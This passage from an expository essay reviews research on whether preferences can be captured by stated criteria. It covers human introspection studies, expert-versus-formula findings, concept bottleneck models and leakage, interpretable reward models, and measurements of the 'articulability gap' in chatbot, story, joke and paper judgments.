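A much larger set of studies found that people can describe their choices well. In *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes* (Morris, Carlson and colleagues, 2025), participants made 100 choices between pairs of homes, each described in a table of nine attributes, such as size and kitchen quality. They then reported how much weight they had given each attribute. The researchers also estimated the weights from the choices themselves and compared these estimates with the participants' reports.

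The average correlation between reported and estimated weights was 0.80 in one study of homes and 0.86 in another. It was 0.57 in a study of movies, where participants had to watch the trailer of a film they had chosen. About half the participants in the home studies had relied on a single attribute, which is easy to report, but without them the correlations were still 0.75 and 0.82. The researchers also recruited observers, who saw another participant's choices and earned a bonus for describing them accurately. The choosers' reports explained two to five times as much of the variation in the weights as the observers' reports did. Nisbett and Wilson had said people do not have this advantage over observers. The correlations were also higher than experts expected, since 147 decision scientists predicted an average of only 0.44 for the home studies.

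The tables made the task easier by listing a few named attributes. Morris and colleagues acknowledge that people may be less aware of an attribute's influence when nobody has named the attribute. The women in the poster study had to produce their own list, as do annotators who explain their choices in writing. The studies suggest that people are better at weighing features on a list than at drawing up the list. The readers of the counselor's file are a partial exception, because they misjudged most of the effects even though the researchers named the five facts for them. However, those facts had been scattered through a long document.

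### Short formulas against experts

In his 1954 book *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction*, the psychologist Paul Meehl compared experts with formulas, by which he meant any fixed procedure that turns recorded facts into a prediction. He found about 20 studies in which both had predicted the same outcomes, such as success in college or whether a parolee would reoffend. In all but one, the formula did about as well as the expert or better. In 2000, William Grove and colleagues reviewed 136 such studies and found formulas about 10 percent more accurate on average. Formulas were clearly better in a third to a half of the studies, while experts were clearly better in 6 to 16 percent.

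Those formulas generally came from records of how earlier cases had turned out. Goldberg (1970), in *Man Versus Model of Man*, tested whether a formula could beat an expert if it was built only from that expert's judgments, without such records. He used data from 29 clinical psychologists who had each judged whether 861 patients were more likely psychotic or neurotic, based on their scores on the MMPI, a standard personality questionnaire. For each psychologist, Goldberg built a formula from the weights on 11 scores that best reproduced the psychologist's ratings. He then compared the ratings and the formula's predictions with the patients' actual diagnoses.

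Eighty-six percent of the formulas were more accurate than the psychologists they imitated, even though Goldberg had built them only from those psychologists' judgments, including the mistaken ones. The average gain was small, from a correlation of 0.28 with the diagnoses to one of 0.31. When Goldberg built each formula from a tenth of the cases and tested it on the rest, 72 percent were still more accurate than their psychologists. Later writers called this method judgmental bootstrapping.

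The explanation is that people apply their own standards inconsistently. A psychologist who is tired or distracted may rate the same profile differently on two days, and a formula does not. Goldberg makes this precise with an equation from earlier research on judgment:

accuracy of the formula = G × Rₑ

accuracy of the judge = G × Rₑ × Rₛ + C × √(1 − Rₑ²) × √(1 − Rₛ²)

Rₑ measures how well the best possible weighted sum of the scores predicts the diagnosis. G measures how closely the judge's weighted sum agrees with that best one, and Rₛ measures how well the judge's weighted sum predicts the judge's actual ratings. The last term captures insight that a weighted sum leaves out, such as noticing that two scores have a special meaning in combination. C is the correlation between what the weighted sums fail to explain in the ratings and in the diagnoses.

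For the typical psychologist, G was 0.68 and Rₑ was 0.46, so the formula's accuracy was 0.31. Rₛ was 0.77, which reduces the first term of the judge's accuracy to 0.24. C was only 0.08, and the insight it represents adds back about 0.05. The formula therefore gains more accuracy from being consistent than it loses by leaving out that insight.

If formulas outperform the judges they imitate mainly because the judges are inconsistent, averaging many judges should remove most of that advantage, and it did. The pooled ratings of all 29 psychologists had an accuracy of 0.35, and a formula fitted to them scored 0.33. Pooling worked better than imitating a single psychologist, but it required all 29 to judge every patient.

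A weighted sum fitted to a person's judgments can be more accurate than the person, even when the true rule is not a weighted sum. Goldberg describes an experiment by Yntema and Torgerson in which people learned a rule that made the effect of one feature depend on the others. One subject reached an accuracy of 0.84 after long practice, and a weighted sum fitted to that subject's answers reached 0.89.

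### Equal weights

Robyn Dawes's 1979 article *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* showed that the weights in a predictive formula often hardly matter. In one of his examples, graduate students at the University of Illinois predicted other graduate students' first-year grades from ten measures, including test scores and college grades. Their predictions had an average correlation of 0.33 with the actual grades. Formulas fitted to their predictions reached 0.50, and adding the ten measures with equal weights, after putting them on a common scale, reached 0.60.

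Changing the weights has little effect as long as each feature counts in the right direction. Suppose a grader scores memos on two uncorrelated features that vary equally. A total with weights of 0.7 and 0.3 correlates at 0.93 with an equally weighted total. Good qualities are often correlated, and if these two features correlate at 0.5, the totals correlate at 0.97. Weights estimated from few cases also contain errors, which equal weights avoid.

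Dawes still saw a use for experts, because he thought that people are good at choosing which features to look at and at judging each one, though bad at combining them. A rubric divides the work this way, with people choosing the criteria and a formula adding up the verdicts. But his results depend on having the right features and knowing whether each one counts for or against. Equal weights would not help the law firm if its list omitted what makes the second memo better, or if thoroughness counted for a memo one day and against it the next.

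### The broken leg

Meehl saw that a formula can fail badly when it omits a decisive fact. He imagined one that predicts whether a professor will go to the movies on a given night. Anyone who learned that the professor had just broken his leg would abandon the formula's prediction. But the formula has no variable for broken legs, and they are so rare that its makers would probably not have found a reason in past data to include one.

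A memo might likewise meet every criterion in a rubric and still rely on a clause that the parties deleted last week. No rubric can list every such fact in advance, though a reader could name the problem as soon as it came up.

Meehl was wary of letting experts overrule the formula, because they tend to see too many exceptions. His broken-leg example is convincing because a broken leg is easy to verify and almost certainly settles the question. A clinician's feeling that a patient is an exception is usually harder to verify and less decisive, and clinicians who overrule a good formula whenever they have that feeling may make worse predictions overall.

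### Preferences that depend on the question

So far, the formulas and the experts have had something definite to predict. Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic found that people's preferences can depend on how somebody asks about them. In experiments that they published in 1971, people compared pairs of bets like this one:

- The safe bet has 35 chances in 36 of winning $4, and otherwise loses $1.
- The long shot has 11 chances in 36 of winning $16, and otherwise loses $1.50.

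On average the safe bet pays $3.86 and the long shot $3.85. Many people chose the safe bet but set a higher selling price for the long shot. In the first experiment, 127 of 173 participants set a higher price for the long shot every time they had chosen a safe bet over a long shot. Lichtenstein and Slovic explained that people who name a price start from the amount they could win and adjust it too little for the odds, whereas people who choose between bets focus more on the odds.

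The effect has proved robust. Lichtenstein and Slovic found it again among gamblers betting their own money in a Las Vegas casino. The economists David Grether and Charles Plott tried in 1979 to show that it was an artifact of poor experiments, but their own experiments reproduced it.

Slovic and Lichtenstein concluded that people often construct a preference when asked for it, and that the method of asking helps shape that preference. If a rubric and a side-by-side comparison rank the same legal work differently, the rubric may have missed something, or each method may have partly created the preference it recorded. Neither ranking is necessarily correct, and a rubric may draw attention to something important that a quick comparison would overlook.

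Lichtenstein and Slovic included the poster study in their 2006 collection, *The Construction of Preference*, but its results suggest that the construction of preferences has limits. The women who wrote down their reasons were later less happy with their posters than everyone else, which would be surprising if writing had simply given them a new preference. Wilson and colleagues inferred that these women had returned to an older, more stable way of judging pictures. A law firm could check for a similar return by asking its senior lawyers to compare the same memos again after a month, without telling them what they had said before.

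### Predicting an outcome or predicting the judgment

The studies of formulas mostly measure success against an outside fact, such as patients' diagnoses in Goldberg's study and students' grades in Dawes's, so they do not contradict the studies of stated reasons. When a psychologist's rating departed from the formula and the diagnosis agreed with the formula, the psychologist was wrong. The law firm has no such fact to check against if it wants memos that its senior lawyers would judge better. If those lawyers consistently prefer a memo that the formula ranks lower, the formula is wrong, because their judgment is what the firm wanted to predict.

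Goldberg's data also show how well a formula can predict the psychologists' judgments themselves. The weighted sum correlated 0.77 with the typical psychologist's ratings, accounting for 59 percent of their variation, and 0.89 with the pooled ratings, accounting for 79 percent. Much of what the formula missed in one person's ratings was therefore noise or personal habit.

This is an impressive result for a list of 11 numbers, but the psychologists had based their judgments on a profile of scores. Those scores were close to a complete set of the concepts needed, so a formula could fall short mainly by combining them too simply. When a lawyer reads several pages of prose, somebody has to decide which properties of the text to list, and a formula may also miss properties that nobody has named.

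If the firm instead cares mainly about whether its memos get clients out of bad contracts, it could collect results and compare them with both the rubric and the lawyers' preferences. The lawyers would then be in the same position as Goldberg's psychologists, and the rubric might predict the results better than their preferences do.

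## What is lost when a model must decide through named concepts

Goldberg's formulas started from test scores that had already been computed. A concept bottleneck model has to score a list of named features itself, from an x-ray, a photograph or a page of text, and then decide from those scores alone. Researchers can therefore measure how much the list leaves out by comparing the model with one that has no list.

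### From input to concepts to decision

Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, gave the design its name and its modern form. Researchers had built similar systems by 2009 to recognize faces and animals, but neural networks without a bottleneck soon became more accurate. One of the tasks that Koh and colleagues chose was grading arthritis of the knee, which works as follows:

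1. The input x is an x-ray of a knee.
2. A neural network g turns the x-ray into ten concept scores, for features such as bone spurs and a narrowed joint space.
3. A smaller network f turns the ten scores into a severity grade, without access to the x-ray.
4. A radiologist can look at the scores and replace any that seem wrong, and f then recomputes the grade.

The whole model is f(g(x)). Developers need training x-rays that radiologists have labeled with both the concepts and the grade. They can train f on the true concept labels or on the scores that g produces. They can also train both networks together, which lets g adjust the concept scores in whatever way makes the predicted grade more accurate.

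The bottleneck barely affected accuracy on this task. On a scale from 0 to 3, the jointly trained model had a typical error of 0.42, against 0.44 for a model without concepts. Replacing two of the ten scores with the radiologists' values reduced the error to about 0.3. On a second task, identifying 200 species of birds through 112 yes-or-no attributes such as wing color, the jointly trained model misidentified 20 percent of photographs, against 17.5 percent for the model without concepts.

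A bottleneck can also remove misleading information. Koh and colleagues pasted the birds onto new backgrounds so that each species always appeared in its own type of place during training, then shuffled the places for the test. The model without concepts had learned to rely on the background and got 63 percent of the birds wrong, compared with 48 percent for the jointly trained bottleneck.

However, radiologists use those same ten concepts to assign the arthritis grade, so the list was bound to contain most of what the model needed. There is no comparable official list of what makes a legal memo good.

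### Completeness

Yeh, Kim and colleagues (2019), in *On Completeness-aware Concept-Based Explanations in Deep Neural Networks*, proposed a score for how much of a decision a set of concepts captures:

completeness = (best accuracy from the concepts − chance) / (accuracy of the full model − chance)

The "best accuracy" is the accuracy of the best possible rule that sees only the concepts. A score of 1 means the concepts lose nothing, and a score of 0 means using them is no better than guessing.

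A cleverer rule for combining the concepts cannot make up for an incomplete set. The reason is the data processing inequality, a theorem about mutual information, which measures in bits how much one thing reveals about another. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) applies the theorem to predictions that pass through an intermediate representation. Let Y be the judgment to predict, X the input, C the concepts and Ŷ the prediction. Then:

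1. The model computes Ŷ from C alone, so Ŷ reveals no more about Y than C does.
2. C comes from X alone, so C reveals no more about Y than X does.

I(Ŷ; Y) ≤ I(C; Y) ≤ I(X; Y)

The difference between the last two quantities is how much information the input adds about the judgment once the concepts are known. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) writes this difference as I(Y; X | C) and calls a concept set complete when the difference is close to zero.

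A model's accuracy is limited because it can do no better than give the most common answer for each combination of concept values. *Benchmarking and Enhancing Disentanglement in Concept-Residual Models* (Zabounidis, Oguntola and colleagues, 2023) describes a case using CIFAR-100, a collection of photographs in 100 classes, grouped into 20 superclasses of five. A model that knows only the superclass has to guess among five classes, so it can be right at most 20 percent of the time. If a model that sees the whole photograph were always right, completeness would be (20 − 1)/(100 − 1), or about 0.19. Yet the superclass supplies 4.3 of the 6.6 bits needed to identify the class, so a list of concepts can contain most of the relevant information and still lead to the wrong answer most of the time.

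### Counting what a list can tell apart

For a rubric with yes-or-no criteria, the limit also follows from counting:

1. With d criteria, each output receives a pattern of d verdicts. There are 2ᵈ possible patterns, so the outputs fall into at most 2ᵈ groups. Ten criteria give 1,024.
2. Any score built from the criteria is some function F(v₁, …, v_d) of the verdicts.
3. Two outputs in the same group have the same verdicts, so F gives them the same score, however complicated F is.
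4. Among any 1,025 outputs, at least two share a group, and no score built from the ten criteria can rank one above the other.

A simple total distinguishes even less. With equal weights, ten criteria produce only 11 different scores.

How often ties occur depends on how the outputs are spread over the groups. If the law firm's memos were spread evenly over all 1,024 groups, two memos picked at random would tie about once in a thousand times. But competent associates meet most of the criteria. If each memo has a 95 percent chance of meeting each criterion, independently of the other criteria, about 60 percent of the memos meet all ten, and in about 36 percent of pairs both memos have perfect scores. The rubric can't rank the memos in those pairs, and a firm that employs good associates will often have to choose between two good memos.

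Adding criteria or using finer scales reduces the number of ties. Ten criteria with five levels each allow 9,765,625 combinations of scores. But breaking a tie is useful only if the new score favors the memo the lawyers prefer, and a criterion about fonts could break thousands of ties without favoring the preferred memos.

### One feature can capture everything

A short list of features can be complete. For any pair of memos, the single feature "the senior lawyers prefer this one" predicts their choice perfectly. Ten yes-or-no features are enough to rank 1,024 memos without ties. The first is whether a memo is in the top half of the lawyers' ranking, the second is whether it is in the top half of its half, and so on. A weighted sum of these ten features, with weights of 512, 256, 128 and so on down to 1, reproduces the entire ranking.

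These features are useless to the firm because a trainee who reads "in the top half of the lawyers' ranking" cannot tell which memos have that property. The need for people to recognize each feature from its name is therefore a much bigger obstacle than the number of features.

Some criteria come closer than others to restating the verdict. A grader asked whether a memo "identifies the governing clause" knows what to look for. "Helpful" gives much less guidance, so a grader who rates helpfulness may largely be reporting which memo seems better overall. Adding such a criterion can make a list much more complete, but a client who asks why a memo scored badly learns little from hearing that it was unhelpful. A high completeness score is therefore useful only if the criteria also help explain the verdict.

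### Sufficient concepts and a rule that is too simple

Even a complete list can fail if the rule for combining the concepts is too simple. Debot and Marra (2025), in *Quantifying the Accuracy–Interpretability Trade-Off in Concept-Based Sidechannel Models*, illustrate this with "exclusive or" (XOR), which is true when exactly one of two statements is true. The senior lawyers' preference for short memos when time is tight and long ones when it is not has this form:

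| Memo is short (a) | Client has a month (b) | Lawyers approve |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | no |
| 1 | 0 | yes |
| 0 | 1 | yes |
| 1 | 1 | no |

The two concepts determine the answer completely. Suppose a grader approves a memo whenever the weighted sum w₁a + w₂b is greater than some threshold t. The first row requires t to be at least 0. The second and third rows require w₁ and w₂ each to be greater than t, so their sum must be greater than 2t, which is at least t, but the last row requires their sum to be no greater than t. No weights satisfy all four rows, and the best weighted sum gets three of them right. A rule that also has a term for the combination, as in the reply to Dancy, gets all four right.

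Debot and Marra also tested models that had to add two handwritten digits. The concepts identified both digits, which is enough to determine the sum, but models that could combine the concepts only linearly were very inaccurate unless they could also use a residual channel, an added path for information outside the named concepts. A linear model gives each digit a separate weight and adds the weights, and no threshold on that total can pick out exactly the pairs that make seven, because 0 + 7 and 1 + 6 equal seven but 0 + 6 and 1 + 7 do not.

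XOR also shows that a missing concept can matter far more than the list's current performance suggests. Yeh and colleagues consider a decision that is the XOR of many independent yes-or-no concepts, each equally likely to be true or false. A model given all but one of them does no better than chance, so completeness is 0, and adding the last concept raises it to 1. A firm that tests its criteria one at a time and drops each one that predicts nothing alone may discard a criterion that would have predicted a great deal in combination with another.

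### Leakage

Trained bottleneck models sometimes perform better than their concepts should allow. This happens through leakage, in which a concept's score carries information about the answer that isn't part of the concept.

*Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* (2021) gives an extreme example. A model must classify handwritten digits as odd or even using only the concepts "is a 4" and "is a 5", and the data contain no 4s or 5s. The true value of both concepts is always "no", so the true values cannot help predict the answer. But the model's scores for the concepts are numbers such as 0.02 or 0.07, and a handwritten 9 may look slightly more like a 4 than an 8 does. The second stage of the model can learn which of these small differences go with odd digits and use them to predict the answer.

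Leakage is consistent with the data processing inequality, which still holds for the scores themselves, because the scores contain more information than the concepts people think they stand for. Rounding each score to yes or no reduces leakage, but *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods* (2025) reports that some remains.

Leakage makes a list of concepts look more complete than it is. *Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) measures leakage as a model's accuracy beyond what the best possible rule could achieve with the true concepts. Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB*, made a similar comparison on the bird photographs that Koh and colleagues had used. They trained several classifiers on human annotators' yes-or-no answers about each photograph, and the best one identified 37.5 percent of the birds.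 A bottleneck model that learned its concepts from the same answers identified 58 percent.

Some of that difference may be legitimate. Each photograph was annotated by only one crowd worker, and the workers made mistakes. A model may also detect shades of color that a yes-or-no answer leaves out. Saralajew and colleagues therefore treat 37 percent as a reference point, not a strict limit. But they also found that much of the extra information came from the wider photograph. When they let each concept score depend only on a small patch, the accuracy they could recover from the scores fell from 72 to 43 percent, while the accuracy of the concepts themselves fell only from 96 to 90 percent.

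These later figures come from models trained on Koh and colleagues' majority-vote concept labels, which are identical for every photograph of a species. A model can get such labels right without detecting the features themselves. If it recognizes the species from the head, it can predict the usual leg color even when the legs are out of view. The 112 labels then serve as a code for the species, much as the ten features above were a code for a memo's rank. The small loss of accuracy from the bottleneck in the bird experiment is therefore much less impressive.

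Leakage also undermines the design's main practical advantage, that people can correct it. Margeloiu, Ashman and Bhatt (2021), in *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, had already found that learned concepts may not correspond to anything meaningful in the image. If the score for "curved beak" actually tracks the species, a birdwatcher who corrects it after looking at the beak may change the prediction in ways that have little to do with beaks. Saralajew and colleagues blurred the relevant body part in photographs and gave them to a model that stores extra numbers behind each visible concept score. The scores, which run from 0 to 1, fell by only 0.034 on average, but the model changed its species prediction in 19 percent of cases.

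Developers can check for leakage by replacing a model's concept scores with the true values. If accuracy falls, the model was relying on something other than the concepts. *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) used this kind of test and found no sign of leakage in its own model, so the problem is avoidable.

Espinosa Zarlenga argues that developers should not always avoid leakage. Any model faithful to an incomplete list of concepts has to give up accuracy, so it is better, on this view, to let the missing information through and keep it separate from the concepts. With only 22 of the bird concepts, a model trained to prevent leakage identified 47.6 percent of species, while one with 500 additional unnamed numbers identified 73.3 percent. A shortage of patterns cannot explain the difference, since 22 yes-or-no concepts allow more than four million. Letting the missing information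 through is reasonable for someone who wants correct answers, but the 47.6 percent figure is the relevant one for measuring how much a list captures.

### Reward models with named concepts

A reward model can use the same design, with a prompt and a response as the input and a predicted preference as the output. An early example is ArmoRM, which Wang, Xiong and colleagues (2024) presented in *Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts*. It scores each response on 19 named objectives, including helpfulness, correctness and verbosity. A small second network reads only the prompt and decides how much weight each objective gets:

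reward = w₁(prompt) × score₁ + … + w₁₉(prompt) × score₁₉

The weights are zero or more and add up to one. For a prompt that might elicit a dangerous response, the model can give most of the weight to safety, which matters less when a student asks for help with algebra. Long responses tended to score higher on most of the objectives, so Wang and colleagues subtracted enough of the verbosity score from each one to remove its correlation with verbosity.

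Such weights can represent the lawyers' view of memo length if the prompt mentions the deadline and the list includes both brevity and thoroughness. They can't represent a preference for responses that have exactly one of two properties (an XOR).

ArmoRM scored 89.0 on RewardBench, which tests how often reward models pick the better of two responses. The ordinary reward model whose underlying language model Wang and colleagues reused for ArmoRM scored 83.6. ArmoRM's largest gains were on difficult chat questions and reasoning, and it did slightly worse on ordinary chat. Deciding through named concepts may have improved its predictions, but the improvement may also have come from extra data, since ArmoRM learned from ratings in eight datasets and preferences in ten.

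In *Interpretable Reward Modeling with Active Concept Bottlenecks*, Laguna, Kobalczyk and colleagues (2025) object that some of ArmoRM's objectives repeat each other, that its underlying language model had already been trained on the same preference data, and that Wang and colleagues did not evaluate the individual concept scores. Without that evaluation, nobody can tell how much the "honesty" score reflects honesty rather than the general appeal of a response.

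Laguna and colleagues built a concept bottleneck reward model with ten concepts: helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity, verbosity, instruction following, truthfulness, honesty, safety and readability. The weight on each concept depends on the prompt and can be negative, so verbosity may count for a response to one prompt and against a response to another. The language model GPT-4o supplied the concept labels by judging which of two responses did better on each concept. Labels cost money, so Laguna and colleagues tested ways of choosing which to request. Requesting the labels expected to be most informative raised concept accuracy faster than requesting labels at random, but accuracy in predicting preferences stayed about the same.

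Models with better concept scores predicted preferences about as well as models with worse ones, which is useful to developers who want readable scores. It also means that preference accuracy is a poor guide to whether a score measures the concept it is named after.

The experiment provides less evidence about human preferences, because it used UltraFeedback, a dataset that does not rely on explicit human preference labels. According to Wang and colleagues, developers turn UltraFeedback's ratings into preferences using either an overall score or the average of the scores for instruction following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness. All four are on Laguna and colleagues' list. When developers use the average, these named concepts determine the preference by construction, much as the radiologists' concepts largely determined the arthritis grade. To find out how much of people's preferences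 a list of named concepts loses, researchers need to train two models on the same people's choices, one restricted to the list and one unrestricted.

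## Measuring how much of a preference can be put into words

The articulability gap is how much better a model trained directly on people's choices predicts them than a model limited to stated criteria. Movva made this comparison for choices between chatbot responses, and Spangher and colleagues made it for judgments of work such as stories, jokes, proofs and research papers. Both report AUC, the chance that a model scores a randomly drawn preferred item above a randomly drawn rejected one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect prediction gives 1.

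### Thirty-two features per dataset

Movva analyzed seven collections of preference data, leaving out prompts with objectively correct answers. Nobody wrote a list of criteria in advance. The features came from the responses, in four steps:

1. A language model turns each response into 1,536 numbers, called an embedding, so that similar texts get similar numbers. Subtracting one response's numbers from the other's gives a record of how the two differ.
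2. A sparse autoencoder, which is a small neural network, learns to compress each record into 32 numbers and to rebuild the record from them. For a typical pair it can use only about four of the 32, and the rest stay at zero. This pushes each number to track one recurring difference, such as emojis in one response but not the other.
3. GPT-5 looks at five pairs for which one of these numbers is large and describes what distinguishes the responses. A smaller model applies the description to 300 other pairs, and the description counts as valid only if the model's answers correlate with the number.
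4. A regression uses the 32 numbers to predict which response people chose:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(α + β₁z₁ + β₂z₂ + … + β₃₂z₃₂)

Each z is one feature, positive when response A has more of it and negative when B does. The regression fits the constant α and the weights β to the recorded choices. LMArena is a website where the public compares chatbots. There, headings, lists and bold text raised a response's chance of winning by 19 percentage points with length held constant. Refusing the request lowered it by 31 points.

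Across the datasets, the 32 features reached an average AUC of 0.672. A reward model trained on the same choices, without any list, reached 0.766. Movva reports that the features achieve 67 percent of the reward model's gain over guessing, but the two averages give a slightly lower figure:

(0.672 − 0.5) / (0.766 − 0.5) = 0.172 / 0.266 ≈ 65 percent

This is probably because the 67 percent is an average of the shares for each dataset. Suppose a list gains 0.09 out of a possible 0.10 on one dataset and 0.12 out of a possible 0.30 on another. The shares are 90 and 40 percent, which average 65 percent, but the list gained only 0.21 out of 0.40 overall, or about 53 percent. The real shares varied even more, from 93 percent on LMArena to 30 percent on HH-RLHF.

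A list much shorter than 32 features can still be useful. *Learning interpretable descriptions of human preferences* applies the same kind of method to six datasets and reports that 5 to 10 concepts account for much of what embeddings can predict.

### Where the missing third goes

Much of the missing third is not due to a shortage of words. Movva's regression on all 1,536 embedding numbers, which have no names, achieved only 77 percent of the reward model's gain. So about 23 of the 33 missing points were lost before the autoencoder reduced the embedding to 32 features, and that reduction lost only about ten more.

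In another respect, 67 percent is too high, because the regression uses the features' numerical values rather than their descriptions. Movva acknowledges that a short description rarely captures everything that affects a feature's value, so the values may contain information that the descriptions leave out, as in a leaky concept bottleneck. On LMArena, only 22 of the 32 features had descriptions that passed the check.

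An accurate description can also give the wrong idea of what people want. In the Community Alignment dataset, responses that emphasized environmental sustainability won 34 percentage points less often. Three quarters of the annotators placed themselves at the political center or left, so hostility to the environment is an unlikely explanation. The examples suggest that people disliked the topic because it was irrelevant, as when someone asked what to wear to a formal event and the response recommended thrift shops. A developer who turned this feature into the criterion "does not discuss sustainability" would penalize good answers to questions about sustainability.

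Still, readable features let a developer find and fix a problem. LMArena users often preferred a response that complied with a harmful request over one that refused. Movva found the 1,000 comparisons in which this feature was strongest, reversed the recorded choices and trained a new reward model. The new model scored 46.2 percent on a safety test, compared with 8.9 percent for the original and 25 percent for guessing, and its other scores were no worse. The original model had learned the same preference, but it had no readable feature that a developer could use to find the comparisons responsible.

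Some Community Alignment annotators had also explained their choices in writing, so the features could be compared with people's own reasons. A language model checked 5,000 explanations against the roughly four features that were active for each pair. At least one feature matched in 60.4 percent of cases, compared with 33.3 percent for four randomly chosen inactive features. This is a good result for a method that never used the explanations. But a feature and an explanation counted as a match if they concerned the same property, even if one treated it as good and the other as bad. Active features also reflect how two responses differ, regardless of which one people prefer. The matches therefore show that annotators tend to mention real differences between the responses, not that those differences decided their choices.

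### Programs, written criteria and a trained model

To test the words themselves, someone has to score each text from the written descriptions alone. Spangher and colleagues did this on a large scale. They collected 2.8 million texts from programming, mathematics, law and policy, academic research, journalism, fiction and humor. Instead of asking people for ratings, they used decisions that communities had already made, such as which papers reviewers accepted and which jokes readers upvoted. From these they built 42 prediction tasks and compared three kinds of model:

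- The first uses only checks that a computer program can run, such as whether a change to some code makes a failing test pass.
- The second adds written criteria, such as "no stumbles read aloud; rhythm holds" for stories. A language model, Gemma-4-31B, reads each text and scores it on each criterion.
- The third, which they call the full model, is a smaller language model, Llama-3.1-8B, trained on the texts and the decisions. One version also receives the criterion scores.

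This splits the stated part of a preference into what a program can check and what needs a reader. The main measures are:

articulability gap = AUC(full model) − AUC(criteria)

articulated share = (AUC(criteria) − 0.5) / (AUC(full model) − 0.5)

One task was to predict which stories got many upvotes on WritingPrompts, a Reddit forum where people write stories from each other's prompts. The criteria reached 0.665 and the full model 0.792, so the gap is 0.127 and the articulated share is 0.165/0.292, or 57 percent. Adding more criteria helped less and less. A list of 8 reached 0.607, a list of 144 reached 0.665, and the curve appeared to level off at 0.668.

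The criteria might have fallen short only because the rule for combining them was too simple, as in the XOR example. Spangher and colleagues tested this by combining the criterion scores in several other ways, including methods that allow features to interact, but the predictions did not improve. They could also only partly reproduce the full model's scores from the criterion scores (correlation 0.56). When they added the remainder of those scores to the criteria as another input, the AUC for stories rose from 0.665 to 0.773. The full model had evidently learned something about the stories that was missing from the criterion scores.

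### Criteria that nobody found

Perhaps the missing information was in criteria that the researchers had failed to think of. They estimated the value of those criteria with capture-recapture, a method that biologists use to count animals they have not seen. If nearly every butterfly in today's net belongs to a species already in the collection, few common species remain to be caught. Here the species are criteria, and each round of the search asks language models to propose more of them. Let μ be the fraction of the last round's proposals that were new, and let G be the AUC gained by searching. Then:

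value of undiscovered criteria ≤ G × μ / (1 − μ)

The discovered criteria make up a fraction 1 − μ of what the search tends to propose, and they have added G. If the undiscovered criteria, which make up the remaining μ, add no more per proposal, they can add at most G × μ/(1 − μ). For stories, G was 0.015 and μ was 0.367, so the limit is about 0.009, far less than the gap of 0.127.

The limit assumes that the search finds the most valuable criteria first, but it often didn't. Spangher and colleagues tested the formula by stopping their searches early and comparing the limit with what the later rounds added. They state in a footnote that the limit held at all 30 stopping points, but in their detailed results it held at 18. It was more reliable later in a search, holding at 13 of 16 points from the third round on.

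A harder test added criteria found by other researchers' methods. On 10 of 13 tasks, the improvement exceeded the limit. For stories, the AUC rose to 0.703, an increase of 0.038, which was about four times the supposed maximum. The formula may describe what one search method would find if it continued, but it is a poor guide to what people could put into words. The full model still outperformed the pooled criteria on nearly every task.

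The study's criteria came from language models or from a collection of 53,413 that people had written for other purposes. An expert writing criteria specifically for the study, such as an editor who had spent years choosing stories, might have written a better list.

### Cues that have nothing to do with quality

The full model's score can also be misleadingly high. On a question-and-answer site, for example, the order in which answers appear helps predict which get votes, and a model can use this without learning what makes an answer good. Spangher and colleagues call such cues spurious and looked for them in several ways. They scrambled the words of a text, because a feature meant to measure argument must be picking up something else, such as length or vocabulary, if it still predicts the outcome on scrambled text. They checked whether a feature still predicted the outcome among texts of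 similar length or date. Finally, they asked a language model whether the feature concerned the quality of the work or only its circumstances.

They deleted some cues from the texts and handled others by comparing only texts that shared them. For the rest, they estimated how much of a model's score the cues could predict and subtracted that part. For stories, subtracting the effect of 70 cues reduced the full model's AUC from 0.792 to 0.737. The articulated share then depends on both the correction and the choice of criteria:

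| Criteria | Share before correction (full model 0.792) | Share after correction (full model 0.737) |
|---|---|---|
| Original criteria (0.665) | 57% | 70% |
| With other methods' criteria added (0.703) | 70% | 86% |

The corrected shares are probably too high. If better stories tend to be longer, subtracting the effect of length also removes some real quality. The table also corrects only the full model, although the criteria may benefit from the same cues. In a more even comparison, Spangher and colleagues gave the criteria model the spurious cues too, and the full model still added 0.099 to its AUC. This is good evidence that the criteria miss something about upvoted stories.

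The evidence is weaker for most other tasks. Of the 13 tasks with a full correction, the full model still scored higher than the criteria in only three: story upvotes, citations of research papers, and, by a margin of only 0.005, whether a government agency agreed with a public comment. Spangher and colleagues consider the other ten results uninformative because the correction deliberately removes too much. These results indeed do not rule out a gap, but they also do not show whether the original gaps came from quality or from spurious cues.

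### Differences between fields

Before this correction, written criteria typically captured at least 85 percent of the predictable preference in programming, mathematics, law and journalism, though some tasks in mathematics and programming had gaps of more than 25 percent. The largest gaps were in creative writing and academic peer review. For research papers, written criteria captured 64 percent of the predictable preference for prizes, 61 percent for conference acceptance and 58 percent for citations. Spangher and colleagues suggest that small research communities set their own standards, which newcomers learn by taking part.

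The correction raises the share for citations to about 82 percent. For acceptance, it lowers the full model's score from 0.777 to 0.654, below the criteria's 0.668, so we can learn little from the 61 percent figure about what reviewers cannot express.

The criteria for jokes on Reddit scored 0.721, compared with 0.760 for the full model, an articulated share of 85 percent, even though Spangher and colleagues had expected humor to be one of the hardest fields to put into words. Programs captured only about 30 percent of the predictable preference in a typical humor task, so a joke's appeal may be easy to describe but hard for a program to check.

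The two strongest criteria for jokes were "misdirection/reveal", which describes how a joke works, and "virality/shareability". The second comes close to restating the question, because a grader that can predict whether people will share a joke already has much of what it needs to predict upvotes. The result for humor therefore depends heavily on what the grader had learned before it was given the criteria.

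### Crowds and committees

The gaps were largest for community votes and smallest for expert selections. For fiction, Spangher and colleagues found no articulability gap in curated best-of lists, but a gap of 57 percent for upvoted stories. Across 28 tasks, the gap also tended to be larger when more people were involved in each decision (correlation 0.46).

Collins's collective tacit knowledge is one possible explanation. Another is that a prize jury may have to defend its decision and so prefer work whose merits it can state. A large crowd might also contain groups with different tastes that one list of criteria cannot describe. The researchers tested this last explanation by building separate criteria for different subfields, but the gap for stories barely changed.

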